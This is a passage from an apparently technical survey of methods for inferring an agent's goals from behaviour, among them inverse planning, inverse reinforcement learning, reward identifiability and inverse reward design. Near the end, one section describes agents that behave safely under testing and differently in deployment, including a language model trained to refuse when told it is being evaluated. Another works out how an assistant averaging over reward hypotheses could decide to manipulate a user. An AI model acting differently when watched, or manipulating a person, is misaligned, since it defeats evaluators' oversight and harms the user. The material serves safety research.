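| Assumption about the agent's goal | Judging as it moves | Judging afterwards |
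|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that may change from time to time | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Whatever the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule did nearly as well as the best model because most paths had an obvious interpretation. The rule failed when the latest moves fitted both goals, A and B, but earlier moves favoured one of them. After the alien had ignored the gap, people rated A almost twice as likely as B, while under the rule the two were about equally likely.

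The choice of goal space mattered more than the choice of β. An earlier version of the work, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), varied β from 0.25 to 4. In the first experiment, the correlation for the model with a single fixed goal stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 across this range. This model did best at low β because it could treat a change of mind only as noise. A surprisingly low best-fitting β is therefore a reason to suspect that the goal space is incomplete.

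These correlations show that people reason roughly like the model, but not that either would correctly infer a real agent's goals, because the experimenters drew the paths and the dot had no goal.

### Agents that plan badly

The exp(β × value) rule describes an agent that knows the value of each action but sometimes picks the wrong one. People more often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model this kind of mistake with an agent that explores possible plans until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again from wherever it is.

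One test game is a maze with three gems and some locked doors, in which each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its first key on the nearest door and then have no key for the next one. It can never reach the gem after that, but an observer can still infer from how it failed which gem it wanted.

The program maintains a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan. It drops guesses that stop matching the agent's behaviour and extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. This takes much less computation than solving the whole maze for every goal in advance. In the gem game, it averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard method based on the exp(β × value) rule. Three quarters of the way through each run, the program ranked the true goal first 74% of the time. The standard method did so 33% of the time, no better than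 chance, because its calculations had not converged. With data from five human players, the program was right 79% of the time at the same stage.

The comparison partly reflects computing limits. In a much smaller taxi game, where the standard method could finish its calculations, it beat the new program by 92% to 67%. In the gem game, a version of the standard method that was given all the test runs in advance reached 80%. But when an agent turned back to fetch a second key, this version still mistakenly assigned a high probability to the yellow gem, because it treated turning back as another random slip. On ten runs that eight people also judged, its answers had a correlation of 0.51 with theirs, compared with 0.89 for the new program.

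These results are from 2020 and cover small puzzles with at most 20 possible goals. The general lesson is to model the kind of mistake the agent makes. For a robot whose map is out of date, that would mean modelling the outdated map.

### Desires with structure

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) builds complex desires out of simple ones with "and", "or" and "then". For example, someone may want either coffee and milk or tea, followed by a scone. Each desire allows one or more *intentions*, which are ordered lists of things to get. This example allows three: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, and milk then coffee then scone. The agent tends to choose the intention with the best balance of reward and cost. The prior gives higher probability to desires with shorter descriptions.

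Suppose an agent visits A and then C, when the other order would have been just as easy. An agent that wants "A then C" would always choose this order, while one that wants "A and C" in either order would choose it half the time, so the observation favours "A then C" by 2 to 1. If the agent does the same the next day, the ratio becomes 4 to 1. The desire "(A or B) then C" also fits, but it is less probable because it is longer and allows other routes.

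The judgements of 33 participants across 19 scenes followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.92 with the model. The correlation fell to 0.80 for a version of the model based only on whether a desire fitted the path and how simple the desire was. An investigator should therefore check whether a proposed desire fits the agent's behaviour and also ask what else the agent could have done if it had that desire.

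In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues use a richer space of goals. They asked people to invent goals for a game in which the player launches a ball at bins, boxes and portals. One was "land the ball inside grey basket, bonus points for breaking the boxes". They collected 394 goals and translated each into a small program that scores any shot. To infer a goal from someone's shots, they score every combination of 100 power levels and 360 angles under each candidate goal. They then spread some of the credit to neighbouring shots, so that a near miss still counts as evidence. This is another way to make the rationality assumption allow for an agent's limitations, in this case poor aim.

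So far, the method only picks the best of several goals that the researchers supply. Language models can generate these candidates instead. AutoToM, a 2025 system, uses a language model to suggest what an agent may believe and want, then weighs the suggestions using inverse planning.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many agents trade several things off against each other, like a driver who accepts a longer route to avoid traffic but not a much longer one. For such agents, the investigator can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each thing matters. The usual starting point is a list of measurable *features* f, such as minutes late, energy used and distance driven over soft floor, and a reward that is a weighted sum of them:

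R(s, a) = θ₁ f₁(s, a) + θ₂ f₂(s, a) + …

The task is to find the weights θ. Rawat and Rust trace how the methods developed. Ng and Russell, who introduced the field in 2000, looked for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour earns more reward than every alternative, by the widest possible margin. This works poorly on real demonstrations because demonstrators make mistakes and respond to things that are not on the list.

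In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can imitate an agent without knowing the reward weights θ. The agent's *feature counts* μ are the average discounted totals of each feature it collects. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the agent's expected total reward is θ · μ. Any policy with the same feature counts therefore earns the same expected total reward, whatever the true weights are. But many sets of weights are compatible with the same behaviour, a problem that affects every method of this kind.

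Ziebart and colleagues, in work from 2008 and 2010, chose among the policies that match the feature counts by taking the most random one, which assumes the least beyond the data. Its randomness is its *causal entropy*, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s) over the agent's choices. The solution is a version of the exponential rule, with β absorbed into the weights:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

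Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a

Q is the value of taking an action and then carrying on, and V is a softened maximum of the Q values. To fit the weights, the investigator increases the probability of the demonstrated actions. The gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, turns out to be very simple:

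gradient = μ(demonstrated) − μ(model)

For a single choice, the log-probability of action a is θ · f(a) − log Σ exp(θ · f(a′)). Its derivative with respect to θ is f(a) minus the average of f under the model's action probabilities. Fitting the model therefore raises a feature's weight when the agent's action has more of that feature than the model's average.

On each iteration, the algorithm computes Q and V backwards in time, simulates the resulting policy forwards to get the model's feature counts, and then moves the weights a small step along the gradient.

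Suppose the only feature is whether the robot turns towards the dock, and it does so nine times out of ten. With a weight of 0, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A full step raises the weight to 0.4 and the model's probability to 0.60. The next step raises the weight to 0.70. The weight settles at 2.2, where the model's probability is 0.9, matching the robot's behaviour. If the robot had turned towards the dock every time, the weight would grow for ever. Weights that keep growing are therefore a sign that the data contain no mistakes from which to estimate the agent's consistency. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights.

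Ziebart's group applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2007, estimates a probability distribution over reward functions, so it is the better choice when there are few demonstrations and the investigator wants to know how uncertain the answer is.

Later methods replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks. Adversarial methods train a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the model's, and improve the model until the classifier fails. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. A learner that had only copied the original behaviour failed completely, while one that had extracted a reward function learned a new way to crawl. This ability to adapt is the main reason to infer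 a reward instead of imitating. Imitation is easier, and may be enough if the investigator needs predictions only for familiar situations. The reward-inferring learner is guaranteed to recover the right reward only under narrow conditions, including that actions have predictable results and that the reward doesn't depend on the action.

By the mid-2020s, the methods worked at very large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved their measure of route quality by 16–24%. A 2025 estimator by Adusumilli and Eckardt works directly from observed transitions, so researchers don't have to model how the world responds to each action. In 2026, Lee and colleagues used the text of serial fiction chapters to estimate what readers want.

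*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are modelled as weighted sums of features, the gap between the fitted behaviour and the best available fit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees shrank only with 1/√n, so 100 times as much data reduced the error bound by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The result holds even if no reward in the chosen space fits the agent exactly. A similar guarantee covers the weights, but its error measure ignores changes in the weights that leave behaviour the same.

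They also note that matching features and maximising the probability of the demonstrated actions give the same answer with unlimited data. With limited data, the answers can differ if actions have uncertain results, because lucky or unlucky outcomes affect the demonstrated feature counts. The entropy method is then still a convex problem, with no false optima to get stuck in, but maximising the probability of the actions is not convex in general.

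### Inference from the state of the world alone

Sometimes the only evidence of an agent's goals is the state in which it left the world. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) shows how to learn from that state. In its main example, a robot enters a room where a vase stands in the middle of the floor. People have evidently been walking around the room for some time. The robot can infer that they care about the vase, because otherwise someone would probably have knocked it over by now.

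The calculation adds up all the histories that could have led to the present state:

P(state | reward) = the sum, over all histories that end in that state, of P(history | reward)

Suppose someone who cares about a vase avoids knocking it over on 90% of walks across the room, and someone who doesn't care avoids knocking it over on 50%. After ten walks, the vase is still standing with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 in the first case and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001 in the second. An intact vase therefore favours the first hypothesis by more than 350 to 1. If the vase is in a corner where nobody walks, it survives either way and provides almost no evidence of whether the person cares about it.

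Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that adapts the maximum entropy gradient. The algorithm has no demonstrations from which to count features, so it averages feature counts over simulated pasts that fit the present state. In their small grid worlds, a robot whose written reward was only for reaching a door learned to go around the vase. A 2021 follow-up used neural networks to teach simulated robots some simple skills from one or a few states.

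The method requires assumptions about how the world works, what state it started in and how long the agent has been active. It works best for states that take effort to produce or preserve. The worn warehouse floor is poor evidence that anyone wants a worn floor, because a robot that didn't care about floors would have worn it down just as much. An unworn strip along the direct route to the dock would be much more informative.

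### Goal, habit or script

All these methods return the best-fitting goal in the candidate space, even if the agent has no goal at all. A good fit therefore does not show that the agent has a goal. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to log π(a | s), the log-probability that the agent takes action a in state s, fits any behaviour perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that fitting a policy directly to the data, without reference to goals, is mathematically the same as inverse reinforcement learning with rewards of this form.

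One response is to measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose such a measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). For a utility function U, they take the policies that the exponential rule produces at different values of β, choose the one that best predicts the agent, and compare it with guessing at random:

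goal-directedness = the maximum over β of E[ log P(action | situation, U, β) − log(1 / number of actions) ]

The average is over the agent's actual behaviour, and the scores add up over its decisions. Suppose the dock is equally likely to be to the left or right of the junction, and the robot can see which. A robot that always turns towards the dock scores 1 bit per decision for the goal of reaching it, the maximum for a choice between two actions. One that does so 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits. A robot that always turns left reaches the dock half the time but scores 0, because the goal predicts its turns no better than chance.

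If the dock were always on the left, the robot with the habit would also score a full bit. The measure can distinguish a goal from a habit only when the situations vary enough for the two to lead to different actions. The score also depends on which utility functions the investigator allows. The robot that always turns left gets the maximum score for the goal of turning left, so the measure is informative only for goals about something other than the action itself, such as where the pallets end up.

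Another response is to treat habit as a rival hypothesis. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that people often predict each other by assuming habitual behaviour. A driver who sees a pedestrian step onto a crossing can use a standard script to predict what she will do next, without knowing where she is going. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour. It then uses Bayes' rule to give each program a probability, allowing for occasional departures from the program, and combines the predictions of the most likely ones.

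They tested ROTE in a grid world and a household robot simulator against a system trained to copy behaviour, a language model that guessed the next action directly, and AutoToM. They report that ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than these and predicted human players about as well as other people did. The grid-world result somewhat favours programs, since ten hand-written programs produced the behaviour there. This objection doesn't apply to the simulator, where the robots ran on language models.

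An investigator can add a third hypothesis to the junction example, that the robot follows the script "turn left here" 95% of the time. If all three hypotheses start equally likely and β = 1, then after two left turns the script has a probability of 0.52 and the trucks hypothesis 0.44. The script is slightly ahead because it gives left turns a higher probability. The dock then moves to the right-hand side, while the guard's post stays where it was. If the robot now turns right, the trucks hypothesis rises to 0.87 and the script falls to 0.06. If it turns left again, the script rises to 0.88.

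The contrast between scripts and goals is less sharp if scripts can be complicated. Some of the programs that produced the grid-world behaviour searched for a path to blocks of a certain colour, wherever the blocks were. If a robot's program can find a way to the dock from anywhere and around any obstacle, it leads us to predict the same behaviour as the goal of reaching the dock would. On Dennett's view the robot has that goal, while on Bennett's view it depends on whether one mechanism accounts for everything the robot does to get there, which its movements alone may not reveal.

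## What behaviour cannot settle, and what extra evidence does

Some questions about a warehouse robot's goal would remain open even after an investigator had watched it reach the dock a million times. A goal or reward function is *identifiable* if enough evidence of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If it isn't, more of the same evidence won't settle the question, and the investigator needs a different kind of evidence or a further assumption.

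### Potential shaping

Some of the ambiguity is trivial. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, does not change the ranking of policies.

*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change with the same property. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this amount to the reward for taking action a in state s:

γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state. Suppose γ is 0.9, the aisle has potential 0 and the dock has potential 10.

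| Move | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in the aisle | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Drive from the aisle to the dock | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay at the dock | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Drive from the dock to the aisle | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

A robot that drives to the dock and stays there gains 9 at once and then loses 1 at every step. Discounting shrinks these losses to 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 9, so the added rewards total zero. If the robot drives straight back instead, it loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting, which also cancels the gain. Over an unlimited run, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does. The best policy therefore stays the best, even though the new reward function makes reaching the dock look like an important goal.

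*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) states the converse for agents that follow the exponential choice rule. If the investigator knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and β, then every reward function that produces the observed choices is a shaped version of the true one. Unlimited data therefore leave only the shaping undetermined. If the agent never errs, even more is undetermined, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

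*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that moves from A to B, which it may do because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

Behaviour also can't show how strong a goal is. A robot that turns towards the dock 90% of the time may value the dock at 2.2 with β = 1, or at 0.22 with β = 10. Even with β fixed, the robot's choices can't show whether they are truly random or respond to things the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that any given sequence of states and actions has the same probability under the standard models of both cases. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to record more of what the robot responds to, such as a pallet in its way.

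### Evidence that removes the ambiguity

The added reward depends on where each action leads, so changing where an action leads can expose it. Suppose that the true reward is zero everywhere, and that the shaped version gives 9 points for the action "drive towards the dock". Someone locks the door between the aisle and the dock, and the robot learns that driving at the door leaves it in the aisle. If its reward is zero, it has no reason to keep driving at the door, but with the shaped reward it collects 9 points per attempt, a discounted total of 90, so it does so for ever. The robot's behaviour at the locked door can therefore distinguish two reward functions that years of ordinary operation could not.

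This works because the 9 points are given for the action. If they were given for reaching the dock, locking the door would remove them, and the two reward functions would still be equivalent.

Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing an optimal agent under every possible set of transition probabilities leaves only the trivial ambiguity. In practice, a few well-chosen changes to those probabilities may be enough to distinguish between the candidate goals that matter.

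A second agent can also help if it is known to have the same reward. Under the shaped reward, a less patient robot, with γ = 0.5, would gain 9 by driving to the dock and lose only 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 afterwards, so it would hurry there. An equally impatient robot with a reward of zero would be indifferent.

Without further evidence, an assumption can select one reward function from the set. Van der Laan and colleagues discuss fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, such as by setting the reward for waiting to zero. This is reasonable for a customer who can choose to buy nothing, but riskier for a robot, for which waiting at the charger may be much better than waiting in a doorway.

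Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to change over time and look for an explanation of the behaviour with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each stretch for as long as some single reward can explain the behaviour in it, and they prove that this finds the minimum. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible. These preferences are sensible if the investigator has reason to think that the agent's reward is steady or simple, but otherwise they are only convenient.

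### Agents of unknown rationality

The discussion so far has assumed that the investigator knows how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They also assume that the investigator already knows the agent's whole policy π, including what it would do in situations that never come up. The task is to infer the agent's actual planner and reward function from π.

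Every reward function is part of some pair that fits. The proof takes one line, since a planner can simply ignore the reward and return π. A robot that always gets the pallets to the dock on time might therefore be any of these:

- a competent robot that wants the trucks to leave on time (p, R)
- an anti-rational robot that wants them to leave late and always picks the worst action for that purpose (−p, −R)
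- a robot that wants nothing and follows a fixed habit (a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero)

Moving the dock can separate the goal of reaching it from a script such as "turn left here", but it doesn't help with this list, because the habit in the third case is a complete set of responses that already covers a moved dock.

The difference between the two robots matters when someone acts on the inferred reward, even though minimising −R is the same as maximising R. A helpful assistant that attributed the reward −R to the robot would try to delay the trucks.

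Such an assistant also has no policy that is safe whichever reward function is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about an agent that doesn't know which reward it should maximise. For any policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

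### Why simplicity is not enough

The natural response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Their argument has four steps.

1. Any pair that fits can produce π by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
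2. The fixed habit can be built from π with a short extra instruction, so it is about as simple as any pair that fits. The same is true of a robot whose reward is 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the fixed habit.

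They prove the first three steps for any programming language in which the extra instructions are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that a reasonable account of a person has to include the size of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Standards of rationality also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds about what is rational when someone argues with them. π doesn't seem to contain any of this information.

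But extra information doesn't always mean a longer program. The shortest way to produce a person's behaviour might be to represent her goals and biases and compute what she does from them. If so, the reasonable pair would be the simplest, and the fixed habit would be slightly longer because it would have to include that computation. The first three steps are compatible with this.

A similar argument could also be made against relying on simplicity in physics. The theory "The universe began empty, and the law is that the following events happen" is barely longer than the shortest description of those events, yet few physicists would abandon simplicity because of it. One difference is that someone who only wants to predict events can often ignore how a theory divides them into laws and starting conditions, while someone who wants to help a person needs to distinguish that person's goals from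 their mistakes.

Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. The proof doesn't establish which of (p, R) and (−p, −R) is shorter, though, so those odds could favour the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that simplicity doesn't guarantee finding the right pair, but not that it will usually find a wrong one.

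### Assumptions, statements and internals

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned by observing behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree.

Weak assumptions of this kind would rule out all the odd robots above. Assuming that the agent gets what it wants more often than chance rules out the anti-rational robot. Assuming that its choices depend on what it wants rules out the fixed habit, and assuming that it cares about outcomes rather than its own actions rules out the robot that is rewarded for following π. Stranger candidates would survive, such as a robot that wants late trucks only on Sundays and always blunders on that day. A few assumptions might rule out enough candidates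 for data to identify the agent's goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann leave finding a sufficient set to later work.

Asking the agent what it wants doesn't avoid the problem, because its answer is also behaviour. The answer is evidence of the agent's goal only if we assume that the agent usually knows what it wants and reports it honestly. This is a fair assumption for most people, although the order of the questions can change their answers.

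Looking inside the agent may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and he has been betting as though he has them. Alice calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will win.

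If Alice were a program, her code could settle the question. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below 50%. But to distinguish them, we must know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, which is hard to establish in a program and much harder in a brain.

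### Wrong assumptions about the agent

Investigators usually make specific assumptions about an agent's rationality, some of them wrong, rather than admit they know nothing about it. How much the errors matter depends on which assumptions are wrong.

A wrong β matters fairly little. If the agent's true β is 1 and the investigator assumes 2, every inferred reward is half as large as it should be, but the best policy is the same.

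Mistaking a systematic error for a random one is much worse. Suppose the robot wants the trucks to leave on time, but a fault in its map reverses the junction, so it turns right towards the guard's post five days in a row. With the values used earlier and β = 1, each right turn is about six times as probable for a robot that wants to help the guard. After five turns, the odds favour the wrong goal by about 8,700 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes of the same kind distort the results of any method that assumes random ones.

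More data don't correct an error in the assumed choice rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's convergence result guarantees only that the estimate quickly approaches the best fit under that rule. If the rule is wrong, the investigator arrives at the wrong reward sooner and with more confidence.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can distort the inferred rewards by any amount. Suppose the robot is equally likely to leave a pallet on a nearby shelf, for a reward of 1, or carry it to the dock, for a reward that comes two steps later. If its discount factor is 0.5, the dock reward must be 1 / 0.5² = 4. An investigator who assumes 0.9 will infer a dock reward of only 1 / 0.9² ≈ 1.23.

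Now the firm installs a lift that gets the pallet to the dock at once but fails half the time. The lift is worth 2 to the robot, so the robot will prefer it to the shelf. The investigator values the lift at 0.62 and expects the robot to choose the shelf. The error grows with the delay. Over ten steps instead of two, the investigator would undervalue the dock by a factor of about 360. Even confusing a discount factor of 0.9 with one of 0.95 produces an error of more than 200-fold over a hundred steps.

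Misjudging where the agent thinks its actions lead has a similar effect. Suppose the robot values being at the dock at 20 and being stuck in aisle A at 0, and has no feelings about the aisle itself. It wrongly believes that aisle A is blocked half the time, so it values entering the aisle at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The investigator knows that the aisle is always open, assumes the robot knows this too, and expects a value of 0.9 × 20 = 18. To explain the gap, the investigator has to conclude that the robot dislikes aisle A by 9 points.

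If the investigator allows every possible reward function, checking the fit can't reveal a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, because the reward log π(a | s) fits perfectly whatever values the investigator assumes. Restricting the reward functions can reveal these mistakes, because a wrong discount factor may then fit visibly worse.

The investigator can check more directly by varying the circumstances. If the dock were only one step further away than the shelf, a robot with the true value of 4 and β = 1 would choose the dock about 73% of the time, compared with 53% under the investigator's estimate. If the investigator suspects a map error, they can show the robot that the aisle is open and see whether the robot still avoids it. Studying the agent's errors on tasks where its goal is already known also helps. Some researchers have used this approach to learn a planner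 from examples, and others have estimated specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the agent's preferences.

### Predicting behaviour in new environments

Reward functions that fit an agent's past behaviour perfectly can still give different predictions of what it will do next. The clearest example is the reward log π(a | s). As van der Laan and colleagues point out, it is one of the shaped rewards, so it is equivalent to the true reward in the original environment. But it fits the same behaviour under any transition probabilities, so it always predicts that the agent will keep making the same choices in each state, however much the building changes. Even unlimited data on past behaviour therefore cannot show whether the robot will adapt to those changes or ignore them.

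We can safely predict how the robot will respond to some changes. If the firm forbids one of the robot's actions and the others still lead where they did before, the shaping terms cancel as usual, and every reward in the set implies the same new behaviour. This covers forbidding the robot to use aisle A but not rebuilding the aisle so that it leads somewhere else, though a manager might well think of the two changes as equivalent. Van der Laan and colleagues use this result to estimate how well an agent would do with fewer options.

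Other agents are part of the environment too. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers and a poacher. Suppose the rangers spend half their time in the north of a park, at random. One poacher gains 10 in the north if no ranger is there and loses 10 if one is. Another gains and loses nothing there, and both value the south at 0. Each expects 0 on average in either place, so each goes north half the time. If the rangers moved all their patrols south, the first poacher would go north almost every time, while the second would still go north half the time.

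In some games this problem is provably severe. If the investigator only watches the follower's response to one fixed strategy, no method, with any amount of data, can bring the leader's loss below a certain level with a probability of more than one half. The solution is to choose strategies that are informative about the follower's rewards. With K interactions, the loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, and provably no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that the follower obeys the exponential rule and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it doesn't cover a poacher with unknown biases.

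When experiments of this kind aren't possible, the investigator should make a separate prediction for each remaining candidate and report the range rather than an average. If the dock moves, for example, a robot that wants punctual trucks would act differently from one that follows the "turn left" script, and an average of the two predictions would describe neither robot.

### Agents that behave differently when tested

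All the tests in the previous sections assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what follows if it doesn't. He calls two hypotheses about an agent *normatively indistinguishable* if they differ about its goals or rules but predict the same results in every test that the evaluator can run. His theorem has three assumptions:

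- The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
- The agent can respond to signs that it is being tested.
- At least two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in all the tested situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no result from those tests can show which of the two hypotheses is true.

This theorem is mathematically weak because its third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, since an agent could also behave differently in untested situations without detecting any test. But detecting tests would explain why the difference falls exactly where the evaluator isn't looking, so that running more tests of the same kind won't find it. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility, and it doesn't establish how likely an agent is to behave this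 way.

He illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, guardrails always mark the safe path. In later use, they are present only half the time. The first agent is cautious and avoids the lava in both conditions, while the second takes a risky short cut whenever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In later use, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

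He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to answer every request with a label for "refuse" if its instructions announced an evaluation and a label for "comply" if they announced normal use. On new requests with the same announcements as in training, it chose the intended label every time. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a switch, but not that models develop one by themselves.

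The switch also became unreliable when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. The model gave a valid label in only a third of 2,880 cases, and all but one of those labels were "refuse". It had apparently learned to react more to particular wording than to the idea of being tested.

The best remedy is to make the tests look like normal use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this can achieve. Let I be the information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested. If tests and normal use are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

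√(2I)

with I measured in natural units. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. That is reassuring for small mistakes but not for disastrous ones. The bound also counts everything that distinguishes tests from use, including the ordinary content of the tasks, so a very small I is hard to achieve.

He concludes that evaluators need information beyond an agent's inputs and outputs. That seems right if they can't reproduce the conditions of normal use, but behaviour may be enough if they can. Ten runs under the conditions of later use, with guardrails present only half the time, would almost certainly have exposed the second agent, because it failed in nearly half of such runs. Evaluators can also watch the agent during actual use, if the first few failures would be tolerable. Evidence from a model's internals doesn't depend in the same way on the model failing to detect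 the test, though researchers still have to establish what the internals mean.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

An investigator doesn't need to identify the goal if all the remaining candidates lead to the same decision. For example, suppose the manager is considering whether to abolish the 18:00 deadline. The deadline should stay whether the robot's purpose is to get the trucks out on time or to give the night guard an easy shift, so the manager can decide without knowing which is the real purpose. The manager will need to know only if the trucks start leaving at midnight.

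Potential shaping is harmless in the same sense if the environment stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues show that every reward in the set gives the same difference in value between any two policies. The investigator can therefore use any reward in the set, including log π(a | s), to find out whether a new route serves the robot's goal better than the old one. Bergerault and colleagues apply the same principle to games, trying to resolve only the uncertainty that would affect the leader's strategy.

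Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is different, because maximising R and maximising −R require opposite actions. Even a very improbable candidate can be dangerous if an assistant averages over all the candidates and can influence the person it serves. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 100, but the assistant could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. It gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that whatever she wants after the manipulation is what truly matters. Manipulating her is worth 1,000 if that hypothesis is true and 95 if it is false. The average is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 95 ≈ 104, so the assistant would manipulate her despite being 99% sure that this would leave her worse off. In a case like this, the investigator has to rule out the improbable candidate or forbid the manipulation regardless of the average.

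## Treating a written objective as evidence of what its author wanted

People who write an objective for a machine have certain situations in mind. A warehouse manager who tells a robot to "keep aisle A clear" is probably thinking of ordinary afternoons, not of a day when someone faints in the aisle and her colleagues put a stretcher beside her. A robot that follows the rule literally would drag the stretcher away. But the manager would have written the same rule whatever he thought about stretchers, so the rule is no evidence that he wants them moved.

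*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a calculation. It distinguishes the *proxy reward*, which a designer writes down, from the *true reward*, which describes what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to choose a proxy the more she values the behaviour it produces in the *training environment*, meaning the situations she considered or tested. The proxy is then good evidence of what she wants in those situations, but may be no evidence about others.

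### From the proxy to the true reward

The method applies Bayes' rule to the designer's choice of proxy, much as inverse planning applies it to an agent's movements. Rewards are again weighted sums of features. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that the robot would collect in the training environment if it pursued the proxy. A designer whose true weights are w values this behaviour at w · φ̃, so

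P(proxy | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | w) × P(w)

Here β measures how well the designer chooses rewards, not how well the robot chooses actions. The normalising term Z(w) sums exp(β w · φ̃′) over every proxy she could have written, where φ̃′ describes the behaviour each proxy would produce.

Leaving out Z(w) can reverse the answer. Suppose the manager could have written only "finish by 18:00" or "finish by 20:00", and wrote 18:00. He may just want the round done, and value the result of either rule at 5. Or he may want punctual trucks, and value the result of the 18:00 rule at 3 and that of the 20:00 rule at 0. With β = 1, comparing exp(5) with exp(3) would favour the first goal by about 7 to 1. Dividing each by its Z(w) gives the probability that he would write 18:00, which is 50% under the first goal and 95% under the second, so his choice favours punctual trucks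 by nearly 2 to 1.

With two possible rules, this is easy. A real designer can choose from infinitely many sets of weights, and finding out what the robot would do under each one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations:

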